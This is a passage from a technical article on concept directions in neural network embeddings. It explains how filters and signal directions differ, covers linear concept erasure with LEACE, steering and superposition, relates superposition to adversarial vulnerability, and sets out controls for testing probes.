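When the cosine between the two directions is 0.1, isolating one concept exactly multiplies the noise variance by about 1.01, a negligible increase. The factor rises to 1.33 at a cosine of 0.5 and to 5.26 at 0.9, where the directions are 26 degrees apart. In the worked example, the angle is 45 degrees and the factor is 2.

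Whether the exact filter is better than $s_1$ depends on how much the second concept varies. Using $s_1$ as the filter avoids the extra noise but leaves $\rho\alpha_2$ in the output. If the two amounts are uncorrelated, the error variance is $\rho^2\,\text{var}(\alpha_2) + \sigma^2$ with $s_1$ and $\sigma^2/(1-\rho^2)$ with the exact filter. The exact filter therefore has the smaller error when $\text{var}(\alpha_2)$ is greater than $\sigma^2/(1-\rho^2)$. For a cosine of 0.9, the variance of the second concept has to be more than five times the noise variance. The least-squares filter balances the two sources of error and has a smaller error than either filter.

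Small overlaps can also add up. For example, 100 directions can be orthogonal to one another and each have a cosine of 0.1 with $s_1$, so every pair, including those with $s_1$, is at least 84 degrees apart. With 50 of these directions present, the squared length of the remainder is $1 - 50 \times 0.01 = 0.5$, and the exact filter doubles the noise variance. With 90, it multiplies the variance by ten. With all 100, $s_1$ is a weighted sum of the others and no exact filter exists. Pairwise cosines alone therefore cannot show that a filter can isolate a concept. That depends on the angle between the concept's signal direction and the span of all the others.

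### Removing a concept

Researchers also use concept directions to change embeddings, for instance to delete a sensitive attribute or test whether a network depends on a concept. The difference between the filter and the signal direction matters in practice for these edits.

The usual way to delete a direction $v$ is to project it out, which means subtracting the embedding's component along $v$:

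$$x - \frac{\langle v, x\rangle}{\|v\|^2}\,v$$

This is an orthogonal projection, because it moves each embedding to the nearest point at a right angle to $v$. An oblique projection also moves embeddings onto a fixed line or plane, but at a slant. Subtracting $\langle w, x\rangle s$ is an oblique projection in which the filter $w$ measures how much of the concept is present and $s$ is the signal direction to subtract.

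The next table shows three edits to $x = \alpha s + \beta d$, again with $s = (1, 0)$, $d = (1, 1)$ and $w = (1, -1)$. The earlier embedding $(5, 3)$ had $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 3$. For the last two columns, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are uncorrelated, each with mean 0 and variance 1.

| Edit | Result | Result for (5, 3) | Covariance with $\alpha$ | Mean squared change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project out $w$ | $(\beta + \alpha/2)\,d$ | (4, 4) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 |
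| Project out $s$ | $(0, \beta)$ | (0, 3) | (0, 0) | 2 |
| Subtract $\langle w, x\rangle s$ | $\beta d$ | (3, 3) | (0, 0) | 1 |

Projecting out the filter makes the smallest change, but it doesn't fully remove the concept. The old probe now returns zero for every image, but what is left of the embedding still has a correlation of 0.45 with $\alpha$, so a new probe would find the concept again. Projecting out the signal direction removes $\alpha$, but it also removes the first entry of the distractor, so grass now lies along $(0, 1)$ instead of $(1, 1)$. A later layer that reads grass from the first entry would no longer detect it. Only the oblique edit removes $\alpha$ and leaves exactly $\beta d$.

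*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) describes existing methods for both orthogonal versions. Mean projection removes the difference between the class means, which is the pattern. Iterative nullspace projection trains a linear classifier and projects out its weights, then repeats this with new classifiers because one round is rarely enough. In the two-dimensional example, the second round would delete the only remaining line and all information about grass.

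### The condition for linear erasure

In *LEACE*, Belrose and colleagues (2023) worked out when such an edit succeeds. They call a concept linearly guarded if no linear classifier can predict it from the embedding better than a constant guess, whichever convex loss function measures the errors. They prove that this holds exactly when every entry of the embedding has zero covariance with the concept's label. For a yes-or-no concept, this means images with and without the concept have the same mean embedding.

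One direction of the proof follows from Jensen's inequality. A linear classifier's average output over a class equals its output at the class's mean embedding. Under a convex loss, replacing a class's outputs with their average never increases the expected loss. The classifier can therefore do no better than it would if every image had the mean embedding of its class. If the class means are equal, it can do no better than giving every image the same output.

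Multiplying the embedding by a matrix $P$ therefore achieves linear guarding if and only if $P\,\text{cov}(x, \alpha) = 0$. This covariance is the pattern multiplied by the variance of $\alpha$, so $P$ must send the pattern to zero. This is why projecting out the filter fails whenever the filter and the pattern point in different directions.

Many matrices meet the condition. LEACE, which stands for "least-squares concept erasure", is the edit that changes the embeddings least in mean squared distance. It rescales the space so that the embeddings vary equally in all directions, projects out the pattern there, and then undoes the rescaling. For a single concept, and with the mean embedding subtracted, these steps reduce to

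$$x - \langle w, x\rangle\, p, \qquad w = \frac{\Sigma^{-1}p}{\langle p, \Sigma^{-1}p\rangle},$$

where $w$ is the least-squares filter, rescaled so that $\langle w, p\rangle = 1$. In the worked example this is precisely the oblique edit in the last row of the table. Belrose and colleagues use the same example with the axes swapped, and they report the same costs of 2 for the orthogonal edit and 1 for the oblique one.

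Their experiments, all on language models, suggest that the difference matters in practice. They erased parts of speech from the input to every layer of seven models, once with LEACE and once with an orthogonal projection that also guards the concept. In LLaMA-7B, prediction error rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text with LEACE and to 3.24 with the orthogonal projection. Erasing random directions had no effect. The orthogonal projection did more damage in all seven models, but it also lacked LEACE's correction for the mean, so the slant may not explain the whole gap.

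In BERT, an older language model, 20 rounds of iterative nullspace projection removed 360 dimensions, yet a classifier could still predict the part of speech better than by always guessing the most common one. LEACE needed to remove only 17 dimensions for the 18 part-of-speech categories. But its oblique projection can lengthen vectors, as in the example, where it turns $(0, 1)$ into $(1, 1)$. At some layers of some models the embeddings grew without limit, so Belrose and colleagues had to mix in some of the orthogonal projection.

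### Erasing a concept that is correlated with another

Removing a concept's signal and making the concept unpredictable are the same task only if the concept is uncorrelated with everything else. Suppose again that fur and grass have a correlation of 0.5. Subtracting $\langle w, x\rangle s$ still leaves $\beta d$, but a probe can now predict fur from $\beta$, because grass tends to accompany it. LEACE prevents this by removing the pattern $p = (1.5, 0.5)$ instead of $s$, which gives

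$$x - \alpha p = \left(\beta - \frac{\alpha}{2}\right) d.$$

The result is uncorrelated with fur across the whole collection, but only because it gives the wrong amount of grass. Among images with the same true amount of grass, the result falls as fur increases, so anyone who knows how much grass an image contains can use the result to work out the amount of fur.

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, prove that this conflict is general for yes-or-no labels. If a sensitive attribute is associated with the label of a task, no edit can guard the attribute both across all images and among images with the same task label while keeping linear information about the task. They propose a variant of LEACE that drops the guarantee across all images and removes the differences in mean embedding that the attribute makes among images with the same task label. Applied to fur and grass,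 the same idea would remove $s$ and leave $\beta d$.

They tested both versions on 19,237 chest X-rays with embeddings from RAD-DINO, a self-supervised model trained on such images. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the attribute to erase was the presence of a chest tube, which treats that condition. Of the images with a tube, 88% showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without. Scores are AUROCs, the chance that a random positive image scores higher than a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. Erasing the tube with LEACE lowered a linear probe's score for collapsed lung from 0.907 to 0.731, while the variant lowered it to 0.865. Among images with the same diagnosis, an attacker that could use a small nonlinear network still detected the tube equally well after either edit, at about 0.77. These results cover only one pair of labels, and very few of the images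 without a collapsed lung showed a tube. On photographs of faces, where most pairs of attributes were only weakly associated, the variant's overall advantage was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

Choosing a better projection does not resolve the conflict. SPLINCE, introduced in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, erases the same direction as LEACE but keeps the covariance between the embedding and the task label unchanged. He et al. found that linear probes retrained after the two edits differed by at most 0.009 on the X-rays. Both projections discard the same direction, and a retrained probe can compensate for their other differences. It can also compensate for the damage that an orthogonal projection does to grass in the worked example, because both $(0, \beta)$ and $(\beta, \beta)$ determine $\beta$. The choice of projection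 therefore matters mainly to later layers that expect the original format.

### What nonlinear readers can still find

An embedding can contain information about a concept even when the group means are equal. Suppose one entry is 0 in every image without fur, and either 1 or −1, equally often, in images with fur. The mean is 0 in both groups and linear guarding holds, but the entry's square is 1 in every image with fur and 0 in every image without it.

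In trained vision transformers, much of this nonlinear information remains after LEACE. He and colleagues applied LEACE to face photographs in four models with 768-dimensional embeddings: CLIP, SigLIP, DINOv2 and MAE, a self-supervised model that learns to fill in hidden parts of images. They averaged the results over 85 pairs of attributes, such as smiling and high cheekbones. A linear probe trained and tested on the images used to fit LEACE scored exactly 0.5, as the theorem guarantees. On photographs of new people, linear probes scored 0.538 to 0.554, because LEACE estimates the pattern from a finite sample. But a small nonlinear network scored 0.863 to 0.903.

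That score shows that at least one assumption of the embedding model fails for face attributes. If an embedding were exactly $\alpha s + \beta d$, with $\alpha$ independent of $\beta$, the oblique edit would leave $\beta d$, and no probe, linear or nonlinear, could recover $\alpha$. The network may represent an attribute along different directions in different images, or a combination of other facial features may predict it. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations. It does show that linear erasure is weak evidence that a network can no longer use a concept, since the later layers of a transformer are nonlinear.

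Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no practical edit can stop every nonlinear probe from recovering a concept while preserving the rest of the embedding, unless one knows in detail how the data were generated. In the worst case, the embedding could contain the concept in encrypted form. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) attempts something more limited, learning an orthogonal projection meant to remove nonlinear information as well as linear. The method assumes that all information about the concept lies within one subspace.

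### Adding a concept

Steering means adding a vector to an embedding to make a concept more present. In the worked example, adding $s$ to $(5, 3)$ gives $(6, 3)$, which contains 3 units of fur and the original 3 units of grass. Adding the fur filter instead gives $(6, 2)$. Solving $(6, 2) = \alpha s + \beta d$ yields 4 units of fur and 2 of grass, so the filter adds fur but also removes grass. In general, adding a vector $v$ changes concept $j$ by $\langle w_j, v\rangle$, where $w_j$ is the exact filter for that concept. Adding $s_i$ changes only concept $i$, because every other filter is orthogonal to it. Adding $w_i$ does the same only if the filters are orthogonal to one another.

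The same reasoning applies to correcting a network that relies on a shortcut. Pahde and colleagues retrained networks with a penalty on the inner product of the prediction's gradient and a concept activation vector. A product of zero means that the prediction does not depend on the concept if the vector is the signal direction, but not necessarily if it is the filter. For example, if the signal direction is $(1, 0)$ and the filter is $(1, -1)$, a gradient of $(1, 1)$ has a product of zero with the filter, but the prediction still depends on the concept.

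On skin photographs that all had an inserted timestamp, ResNet18's accuracy was 54% before correction, 54% to 60% with the four filters and 73% with the pattern. On clean images, the pattern lowered accuracy from 84% to 76%, while the filters kept it at 82% or above. For the brightened hand X-rays, the best filter did better than the pattern in ResNet18. Pahde and colleagues suspect that other useful signals were correlated with the brightness direction.

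Language models provide a more systematic comparison. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, constructed a continuous series of directions from a filter to the difference of means by computing

$$(\Sigma_W + \lambda I)^{-1}(\mu_+ - \mu_-)$$

for different values of $\lambda$. Here $I$ is the identity matrix. A small $\lambda$ gives a filter, and a very large one gives the direction of the pattern. They adjusted the steering strength so that every direction disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text equally. For truthfulness and sentiment, the best directions for steering lay closer to the pattern than the best ones for probing in 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept. The pattern itself was not always best. In the main experiment on sentiment, an intermediate direction steered 27% to 56% more strongly, though this advantage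 shrank or disappeared when the texts used for probing and steering matched.

Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, raise a more basic objection to adding a probe's vector. They argue that the vector is a rule for turning embeddings into numbers, and that treating it as a displacement assumes ordinary distance is the right measure of side effects. They instead measure side effects by the change in the model's output probabilities. In one test, they used MetaCLIP-2, a CLIP-type model, to assign probabilities to images given the caption "a photo of one cat", and steered the caption's embedding from cat towards dog. When they added the probe's vector, an image with both a cat and a dog became the most probable partway through.

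Their alternative, dual steering, adds the probe's vector to the probability-weighted average of the image vectors, then finds the caption embedding that produces this new average. In the test, probability moved directly from images of cats to the corresponding images of dogs. Park and colleagues prove that dual steering minimises the change in everything other than the target concept if the probe is accurate and the output probabilities split cleanly into a part for the concept and a part for the rest. The proof covers only embeddings that determine probabilities in this way, such as CLIP's final embeddings.

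## More concepts than dimensions

A 768-dimensional embedding cannot have an exact filter for each of 1,000 concepts whose amounts vary freely. It can still hold all 1,000 in recoverable form if only a few are present at a time and the readout includes a nonlinear step, such as ignoring small values. This is called superposition. It causes interference, which means that reading one concept also picks up some of the others.

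### What counts as superposition

As before, let concept $i$ have the signal direction $s_i$ and the amount $\alpha_i$, now with $c$ concepts in $d$ dimensions. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, say that a set of concepts is in superposition if it meets two conditions:

- Interference: every signal direction in the set has a nonzero inner product with at least one other.
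- Recoverability: a single decoder, which can be any function of the embedding, estimates every concept in the set with an $R^2$ of at least $1 - \varepsilon$.

For an estimate $\hat\alpha_i$, the accuracy measure is

$$R_i^2 = 1 - \frac{\text{E}\,[(\alpha_i - \hat\alpha_i)^2]}{\text{var}(\alpha_i)}.$$

It is 1 for a perfect estimate and 0 for an estimate no better than always guessing the mean. The researcher chooses the tolerance $\varepsilon$. A concept is in linear superposition if a linear decoder reaches the required accuracy for it, and in nonlinear superposition if only a nonlinear decoder does.

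These two conditions do not require more concepts than dimensions. The directions $(1, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$ from the earlier example meet both, although two concepts could fit into two dimensions without overlap. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) also requires more concepts than dimensions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) keeps the two conditions but also counts the recoverable concepts per dimension, and a count above one is superposition in the usual sense.

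### Neurons that respond to several features

Superposition was first used to explain polysemantic neurons, but a neuron can respond to several features without it. If two concepts have signal directions $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, each neuron responds to one concept. Rotating both directions by 45 degrees gives $(0.71, 0.71)$ and $(-0.71, 0.71)$. Both neurons now respond to both concepts, but the directions are still orthogonal, so each direction can serve as its concept's filter without interference. Shi and colleagues use this example to argue that superposition has to be defined by the directions, because single neurons' responses depend on the choice of axes.

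Vaithinathan Aravindan, Jha and Kulkarni (2025), in *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?*, looked for superposition in the image network of CLIP ViT-L/14. They generated 500 pictures of simple objects and described them by 16 features: five shapes, six colours and five positions. Each of the network's 24 feedforward blocks has 1,024 output neurons. For each neuron, they counted how often each feature occurred in the 30 images that activated it most. One neuron in block 16 responded strongly to circles, squares and the colour pink, and they concluded that neurons like this prove superposition.

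These results do not show superposition as defined above. With 16 features and 1,024 neurons per block, every feature could have its own orthogonal direction, and a simple rotation of those directions could produce the same neuron. The researchers did not estimate the features' directions, so they could not measure whether the directions overlap. They also did not test whether a decoder could recover the features from the activations.

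Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues also compared neuron sharing with how well CLIP's final embeddings separate pairs of features, such as red and square. Pairs with a higher sharing score had closer group centres and more misclassified images, though the researchers call the correlation weak. The score is also flawed because it adds up each neuron's preference for the first feature and its preference for the second, over the 1,000 most selective neurons. A neuron that responds only to red therefore adds as much to the score for red and square as one that responds equally to both. Hollard, Mohimont and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Superposition and Interference in State-of-the-Art Low-Parameter Vision Models*, measure overlap between feature maps in small convolutional networks, which is also not the same as overlap between the directions of known concepts.

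### The toy model

Elhage and colleagues based their 2022 theory on a toy model. Its inputs are lists of $c$ artificial features. Each feature is zero with a fixed probability, called the sparsity, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into $d$ dimensions, with $d$ smaller than $c$, and then reconstructs every feature using its own signal direction as the filter:

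$$\hat\alpha_i = \text{ReLU}\Bigl(\|s_i\|^2\alpha_i + \sum_{j \neq i}\langle s_i, s_j\rangle\,\alpha_j + b_i\Bigr)$$

The first term is the signal and the sum is the interference. The number $b_i$ is a trained bias, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.

Shi and colleagues analyze the smallest case, in which two independent features share one dimension. Each feature is 1 with probability $p$ and otherwise 0, and their directions are $1$ and $-1$, so the embedding is $\alpha_1 - \alpha_2$. The decoder outputs the first feature for a positive number and the second for a negative number. It is wrong only when both features are present and cancel, which has probability $p^2$. The resulting $R^2$ is $1 - p/(1-p)$, or 0.89 for $p = 0.1$ and 0.99 for $p = 0.01$. No linear decoder can exceed an $R^2$ of 0.5, however rare the features are, so this is non-linear superposition. Storing the first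 feature perfectly and always predicting zero for the second gives an expected squared error of $p$, compared with $2p^2$ for the shared dimension. Sharing is better whenever $p$ is below one half, and its relative advantage grows as the features become rarer.

Opposite directions produce only negative interference, which the ReLU removes by itself. Removing positive interference also requires a negative bias. For example, under some conditions the toy model learns five directions of length one spread evenly in a plane. Each direction has a cosine of 0.31 with its two neighbours and −0.81 with the other two. If one feature has the value 1 and the rest are absent, the five inner products are 1, 0.31, 0.31, −0.81 and −0.81. A bias of −0.31 followed by the ReLU sets the four wrong readings to zero, but it also lowers the correct reading to 0.69, and a feature with a value below 0.31 is read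 as zero.

A nonlinear decoder cannot correct every error. In the earlier example of three directions 120 degrees apart, the ReLU exactly recovers any feature that is present alone. But no decoder can distinguish an input with all three features equally present from an input with none, because both have an embedding of zero.

When Elhage and colleagues trained the model, some features got their own dimension, some shared dimensions and others were dropped, depending on the sparsity and on how heavily the loss function weighted each feature. The shared arrangements included opposite pairs, triangles, pentagons and tetrahedra.

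### Interference among 32,000 directions

For DINOv2-B, for example, Fel and colleagues chose to use 32,000 unit-length directions in the model's 768 dimensions, with eight active per token. If the directions are random, the squared cosine between two of them averages $1/768$, so a typical cosine has a magnitude of about 0.036.

The Welch bound gives a lower limit on the coherence of any such set. It follows from the table of all inner products between the $c$ directions, in four steps:

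1. The diagonal entries are all 1, so the eigenvalues of the table add up to $c$.
2. The directions lie in $d$ dimensions, so at most $d$ eigenvalues differ from zero, and their squares add up to at least $c^2/d$.
3. The sum of the squared eigenvalues equals the sum of all the squared entries. Subtracting the $c$ ones on the diagonal leaves at least $c(c-d)/d$ for the $c(c-1)$ other entries.
4. The average squared cosine is therefore at least $(c-d)/(d(c-1))$, and the largest absolute cosine cannot be smaller than the square root of the average.

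The coherence $\mu$ must therefore satisfy

$$\mu \geq \sqrt{\frac{c-d}{d\,(c-1)}},$$

which is also about 0.036 for 32,000 directions in 768 dimensions. The typical cosine of random directions is thus already about as small as it can be, but their coherence is much larger, because it depends on the closest pair. Among the 512 million pairs of 32,000 random directions, the largest absolute cosine is about 0.21. The optimised set of Fel and colleagues has a coherence of 0.066.

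When eight concepts are active, each with an amount of 1, and a decoder reads one of them along its signal direction, the other seven each add or subtract about 0.036. If the signs are random, these contributions partly cancel and typically sum to $\sqrt{7} \times 0.036$, or about 0.1. If all seven have the same sign, the interference for a set of directions at the Welch bound is $7 \times 0.036$, or about 0.25, so the reading can be as low as 0.75 or as high as 1.25 instead of 1.

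An error of 0.1 is small for one concept, but the errors add up over 32,000 concepts. With random directions, the decoder's total squared error is about 333, while a decoder that always output zero would have a total of only 8. A threshold removes most of this error. If the decoder sets every reading below 0.5 to zero, a false alarm requires interference nearly five times the typical size. In this example, only about 2% of embeddings have a false alarm for any of the 32,000 concepts.

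Better linear filters would not remove the need for a threshold. Shi and colleagues give a lower limit on the total error of any linear decoder when the concepts are uncorrelated and have equal variance. This limit implies that the average $R^2$ is at most $d/c$, which is 2.4% here.

A linear probe can succeed even when $R^2$ is low, because $R^2$ compares the error with the concept's own variance. A concept that is active in one token out of 4,000 has a variance of only 0.00025, far less than the interference variance of about 0.01. But a yes-or-no probe includes a threshold, and a threshold at 0.5 would detect the concept almost every time. The success of such a probe is therefore compatible with non-linear superposition.

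### Recovering a sparse code

A threshold treats each concept separately. A decoder can also search for a small set of directions that together add up to the embedding. The search can be trusted only if no other set of the same size or smaller produces the same embedding. When at most $k$ concepts are active, this is guaranteed if

$$k < \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{1}{\mu}\right).$$

To see why, suppose two different codes, each with at most $k$ active concepts, produced the same embedding. Subtracting one from the other would give a weighted sum of at most $2k$ directions that equals zero. Let $C$ be the largest absolute weight, and take the inner product of the sum with the direction that has this weight. That direction contributes $C$ in absolute value, and the others contribute at most $(2k-1)\mu C$ in total. They can cancel it only if $(2k-1)\mu$ is at least 1, which the condition rules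 out. Under the same condition, a standard method called basis pursuit finds the code by minimising the sum of the absolute amounts.

The table applies the condition to 32,000 directions in 768 dimensions. The third column is seven times the coherence, using unrounded values.

| Set of directions | Coherence | Upper limit on interference from seven others | Largest guaranteed $k$ |
|---|---|---|---|
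| At the Welch bound | 0.036 | 0.25 | 14 |
| Optimised by Fel and colleagues | 0.066 | 0.46 | 8 |
| Random | 0.21 | 1.5 | 2 |

For random directions, the guarantee covers only two active concepts, although a simple threshold recovered eight in about 98% of embeddings. The condition is strict because it has to hold for every combination of concepts and treats every pair as if it overlapped as much as the closest pair. It is sufficient but not necessary, so recovery can work well even when the condition fails.

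Guarantees based on whole groups of directions instead of pairs allow many more active concepts. Shi and colleagues report that, with suitable directions such as random ones, basis pursuit needs a number of dimensions proportional to $k \log(c/k)$. They cite a result from Garg and colleagues that a single linear map needs nearly $k^2$ times a logarithm to read every combination of $k$ concepts to within a fixed error. For eight active concepts out of 32,000, $k\ln(c/k)$ is about 66 and $k^2\ln c$ is about 660. Both results leave constant factors open, so these figures are not actual widths, but they show how much a decoder can reduce the dimensions needed by exploiting sparsity. It is uncertain how much of this applies to DINOv2-B, because the directions that Fel and colleagues learned from it are less evenly spread than their optimised set.

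### When interference helps

The calculations so far treat concepts as unrelated, so interference acts as noise. In real data many concepts occur together, and then interference can carry useful information. Suppose two features always have the same amount and share one dimension, with $s_1 = s_2 = 1/\sqrt{2}$. Reading the first feature along its own direction gives $\alpha_1/2 + \alpha_2/2 = \alpha_1$, which is correct even though half of it is interference from the second feature.

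Prieto and colleagues generalise this example. If the amounts of all $c$ features vary within $d$ dimensions, a linear decoder can recover every feature after subtracting the means. The interference then equals $(1 - \|s_i\|^2)\,\alpha_i$, so it always adds to the signal. This solution also needs smaller weights. The squared lengths of its directions sum to $d$, compared with about $c$ when a network gives each feature a direction of length one and filters out the interference. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, therefore favours this solution.

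They tested the idea on text, where the features are known and naturally correlated. They took 10,000 frequent words from a collection of Wikipedia articles and recorded which of them occurred in each passage of 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs. They then trained an autoencoder with the same design as the toy model to compress and reconstruct these lists, using 1.6 million passages.

With 200 dimensions, the directions of related words, such as sports terms or names, formed clusters. The clusters faded with 800 dimensions but returned when the researchers added weight decay. The twelve months formed a circle in calendar order because nearby months tend to occur in the same passages. A linear decoder recovered the months with an $R^2$ of 0.98, although no two of their directions were orthogonal. "December" also raised the reading for "Christmas", but the months' contributions nearly cancelled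 when a passage contained all twelve.

Words related to the Beatles relied on interference even more. The model reconstructed "Beatles" and the band members' surnames with an $R^2$ above 0.5 in real passages, but near zero when one of these words was the only word in the input. For 81% of the passages that contained "Beatles", the other words improved its reconstruction. The negative bias and the ReLU also suppressed the reading for "Beatles" when similar words appeared without it. In a model with 800 dimensions, at a required $R^2$ of 0.5, the 522 most frequent words were in linear superposition and 4,073 others were in non-linear superposition.

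These results come from text and from small autoencoders that use the same directions for writing and reading. Images also contain correlated concepts, so a vision transformer could use interference in the same way. The experiment does not test this. A readout that depends on related concepts would have the same weakness as the fur filter that responds to grass.

A circle or other orderly arrangement does not by itself establish superposition. Prieto and colleagues also trained a network to judge the relative positions of US cities, using data in which no two cities were correlated. The embeddings still formed a map because the network had encoded each city's two coordinates linearly.

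### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input with a small, deliberately chosen change that makes a network give a wrong answer. Superposition offers one explanation for why such changes exist. In ordinary inputs, interference stays small because few concepts are active and their contributions partly cancel. An attacker can change many concepts slightly, choosing the sign of each change so that the contributions add up rather than cancel.

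The 32,000 random directions show how large this effect could be. Suppose an attacker can change the amount of every concept freely and wants to raise the reading of one absent concept by 0.5. Changing only that concept requires a change of 0.5. If the attacker instead changes every concept in proportion to its overlap with the target, the vector of changes has a length of only about 0.08, and a typical concept changes by 0.0004. This figure is only an illustration, because real attackers change pixels and cannot set the concepts independently.

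In the original toy model, vulnerability to attacks more than tripled as superposition formed. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, repeated the test with 100 features in 20 dimensions and a stronger attack. Models trained on sparser features had more superposition and were more vulnerable, apart from a dip where the features formed opposite pairs. Training new models partly on attacked inputs, a method called adversarial training, lowered both vulnerability and the number of features per dimension.

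In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) found that adversarial training reduces superposition in the toy model because the network drops features. In one experiment, 30 features had an amplitude of 6 and 70 had an amplitude of 0.2. The adversarially trained models dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four sparsity levels tested. This result may depend on the large difference in amplitude, because Elimadi scaled the attacks to the size of the whole input, which the strong features dominate. A single attack could therefore be several times larger than a weak feature.

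The features in trained image networks are unknown, so researchers must measure superposition indirectly, and two such measures disagree. Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders on ImageNet-trained ResNet18 models of varying robustness. At the same sparsity, the autoencoders reconstructed the more robust models' activations more accurately. Gorton and Lewis interpret this as a sign of less superposition, but robust training could also make activations easier to reconstruct for other reasons.

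In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) instead measured how evenly a sparse autoencoder's activity is spread over its dictionary, and converted this into an effective number of features. They tested fully connected networks, convolutional networks and ResNet-18 on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. Adversarial training lowered the number of features for complex tasks or small networks, but raised it when the task was simple and the network had ample capacity, even as the networks became more robust. If the measure is accurate, a network can become more robust without reducing superposition. But both measures depend on how well the autoencoder recovers the network's features.

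Stevinson and colleagues avoided this problem by studying the classes at a network's output, whose weight vectors are known. They began with an artificial task and a linear network that had fewer dimensions than classes. The attacks found by a standard search closely matched the best attack predicted from the overlaps, with cosines of 0.92 to 0.97. When every class had its own dimension, all 1,000 attacks failed. The overlaps also explained why an attack on one network often works on another. With uncorrelated inputs, separately trained networks arranged the classes differently and 5% of attacks transferred, but 98% transferred when correlations in the data forced the networks into nearly the same arrangement.

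They then trained small vision transformers, with 12 layers and 384-dimensional embeddings, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, STL-10 and TinyImageNet. Before the classifier they inserted a narrow layer, which forced the classes to share dimensions. For each successful attack, they measured how much the pixel changes pushed the network towards each class. They compared these values with the overlaps between the classifier's weight vectors, leaving out the original class and the target. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the correlation was 0.89 with a two-dimensional layer and 0.16 with a ten-dimensional one. On CIFAR-100, it fell from 0.61 with 20 dimensions to 0.34 with 100.

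The effect also appeared without a narrow layer. In CIFAR-10 models trained with increasing weight decay, the number of dimensions needed to explain 95% of the variance fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

This is evidence that overlaps influence attacks on vision transformers, but it concerns output classes rather than concepts such as fur. The classifier's weight vectors are filters, which can overlap even when the signal directions are orthogonal. The strongest result also required compression so severe that the model with the two-dimensional layer classified only 59% of ordinary images correctly, compared with 89% for the ten-dimensional one. Shi and colleagues found that resistance to attacks stayed low and roughly constant across layer widths, so the networks remained vulnerable even where the overlaps explained little about the attacks. This fits the conclusion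 of Stevinson and colleagues that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but has not been shown to be necessary.

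## Finding and testing the direction of a named concept

Estimating a filter or a pattern for a named concept such as "fur" always produces a vector, even if the network does not represent fur at all. A convincing study therefore also has to show that a probe can read the concept from new images, that it does so better than a probe trained on shuffled labels or on an untrained network, that it still works when the things that usually appear with the concept are absent, and that the network itself uses the concept. Passing one of these tests does not guarantee passing the next.

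### What each test rules out

A probe has to be tested on images that were not used to train it or to choose its penalty, threshold or layer. Perfect accuracy on 100 training images is no evidence of a concept direction, because a linear classifier in 768 dimensions can almost always fit any labels for up to 769 images. If the probe uses patch tokens, all patches from an image have to go into the same data split, because neighbouring patches of one animal are nearly identical.

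Even on new images, some of a probe's accuracy comes from luck. On 100 test images split equally between two groups, a probe that guesses scores 50% on average, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. If a researcher tests twelve layers and reports the best score, that score averages about 58% when every probe is guessing, assuming that the layers' errors are independent. The researcher can measure this effect directly by repeating the whole procedure with randomly shuffled labels.

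Probing an untrained network tests whether training produced the concept. Each patch in DINOv2-B consists of 14 × 14 × 3 = 588 colour values, which the first step multiplies by a matrix to give 768 numbers. A random matrix of this size almost surely loses no information. Before the network adds the position embedding, a linear probe can therefore compute a patch's average redness exactly, whether or not the network has been trained. A control with shuffled labels would not show that training was unnecessary, because the untrained embedding does contain the colour.

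Neither control detects a companion. Suppose that grass appears in 90% of the images with fur and 10% of those without. A probe that responds only to grass scores 90% on new images from the same collection. It also passes the shuffled-label control, and it can outscore a probe on an untrained network if training made grass easier to read. The researcher can detect the companion only by separately scoring images with fur but no grass and images with grass but no fur, all of which this probe gets wrong. The "horse" probes of Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues show why this test matters, since they worked fairly well without any training images of horses.

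A probe that passes all these tests shows only that the information is available in the embedding. In the worked example with $s = (1, 0)$ for fur and $d = (1, 1)$ for grass, the filter $(1, -1)$ reads fur exactly. But a later layer that uses only the second entry of the embedding responds to grass but not to fur. To find out what the network uses, we have to change the embedding and observe the output.

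### RCAV and the direction of the perturbation

Pfau and colleagues introduced a test of this kind, RCAV, in 2020. Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025), in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, use it as follows:

1. Add a multiple of the concept's direction to an image's embedding at one layer.
2. Run the rest of the network and check whether the probability of a chosen class rises or falls.
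3. Combine the results for many images into a score from −1 to 1. The extremes mean that the class consistently loses or gains, and 0 means no consistent effect.
4. Repeat the test with random directions and accept the concept's score only if it is significantly more extreme than theirs.

TCAV, the older test, uses only the gradient at the original embedding, while RCAV takes a step of finite size. RCAV's score ignores how much the step changes the class probability, so a consistent rise of 0.001 counts as much as a consistent rise of 0.5.

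The original version of RCAV moved the embedding along the filter. Pahde and colleagues argued for moving it along the signal direction instead, and Doumanoglou and colleagues follow them. Adding the fur filter $(1, -1)$ also removes grass, so if a class's score rises with grass alone, RCAV would give fur a negative effect. Moving along $(1, 0)$ correctly has no effect on that score. However, the estimated signal direction must not include other concepts. When fur and grass have a correlation of 0.5, the pattern is $(1.5, 0.5)$, and moving along it adds half a unit of grass. RCAV would then attribute the effect of grass to fur.

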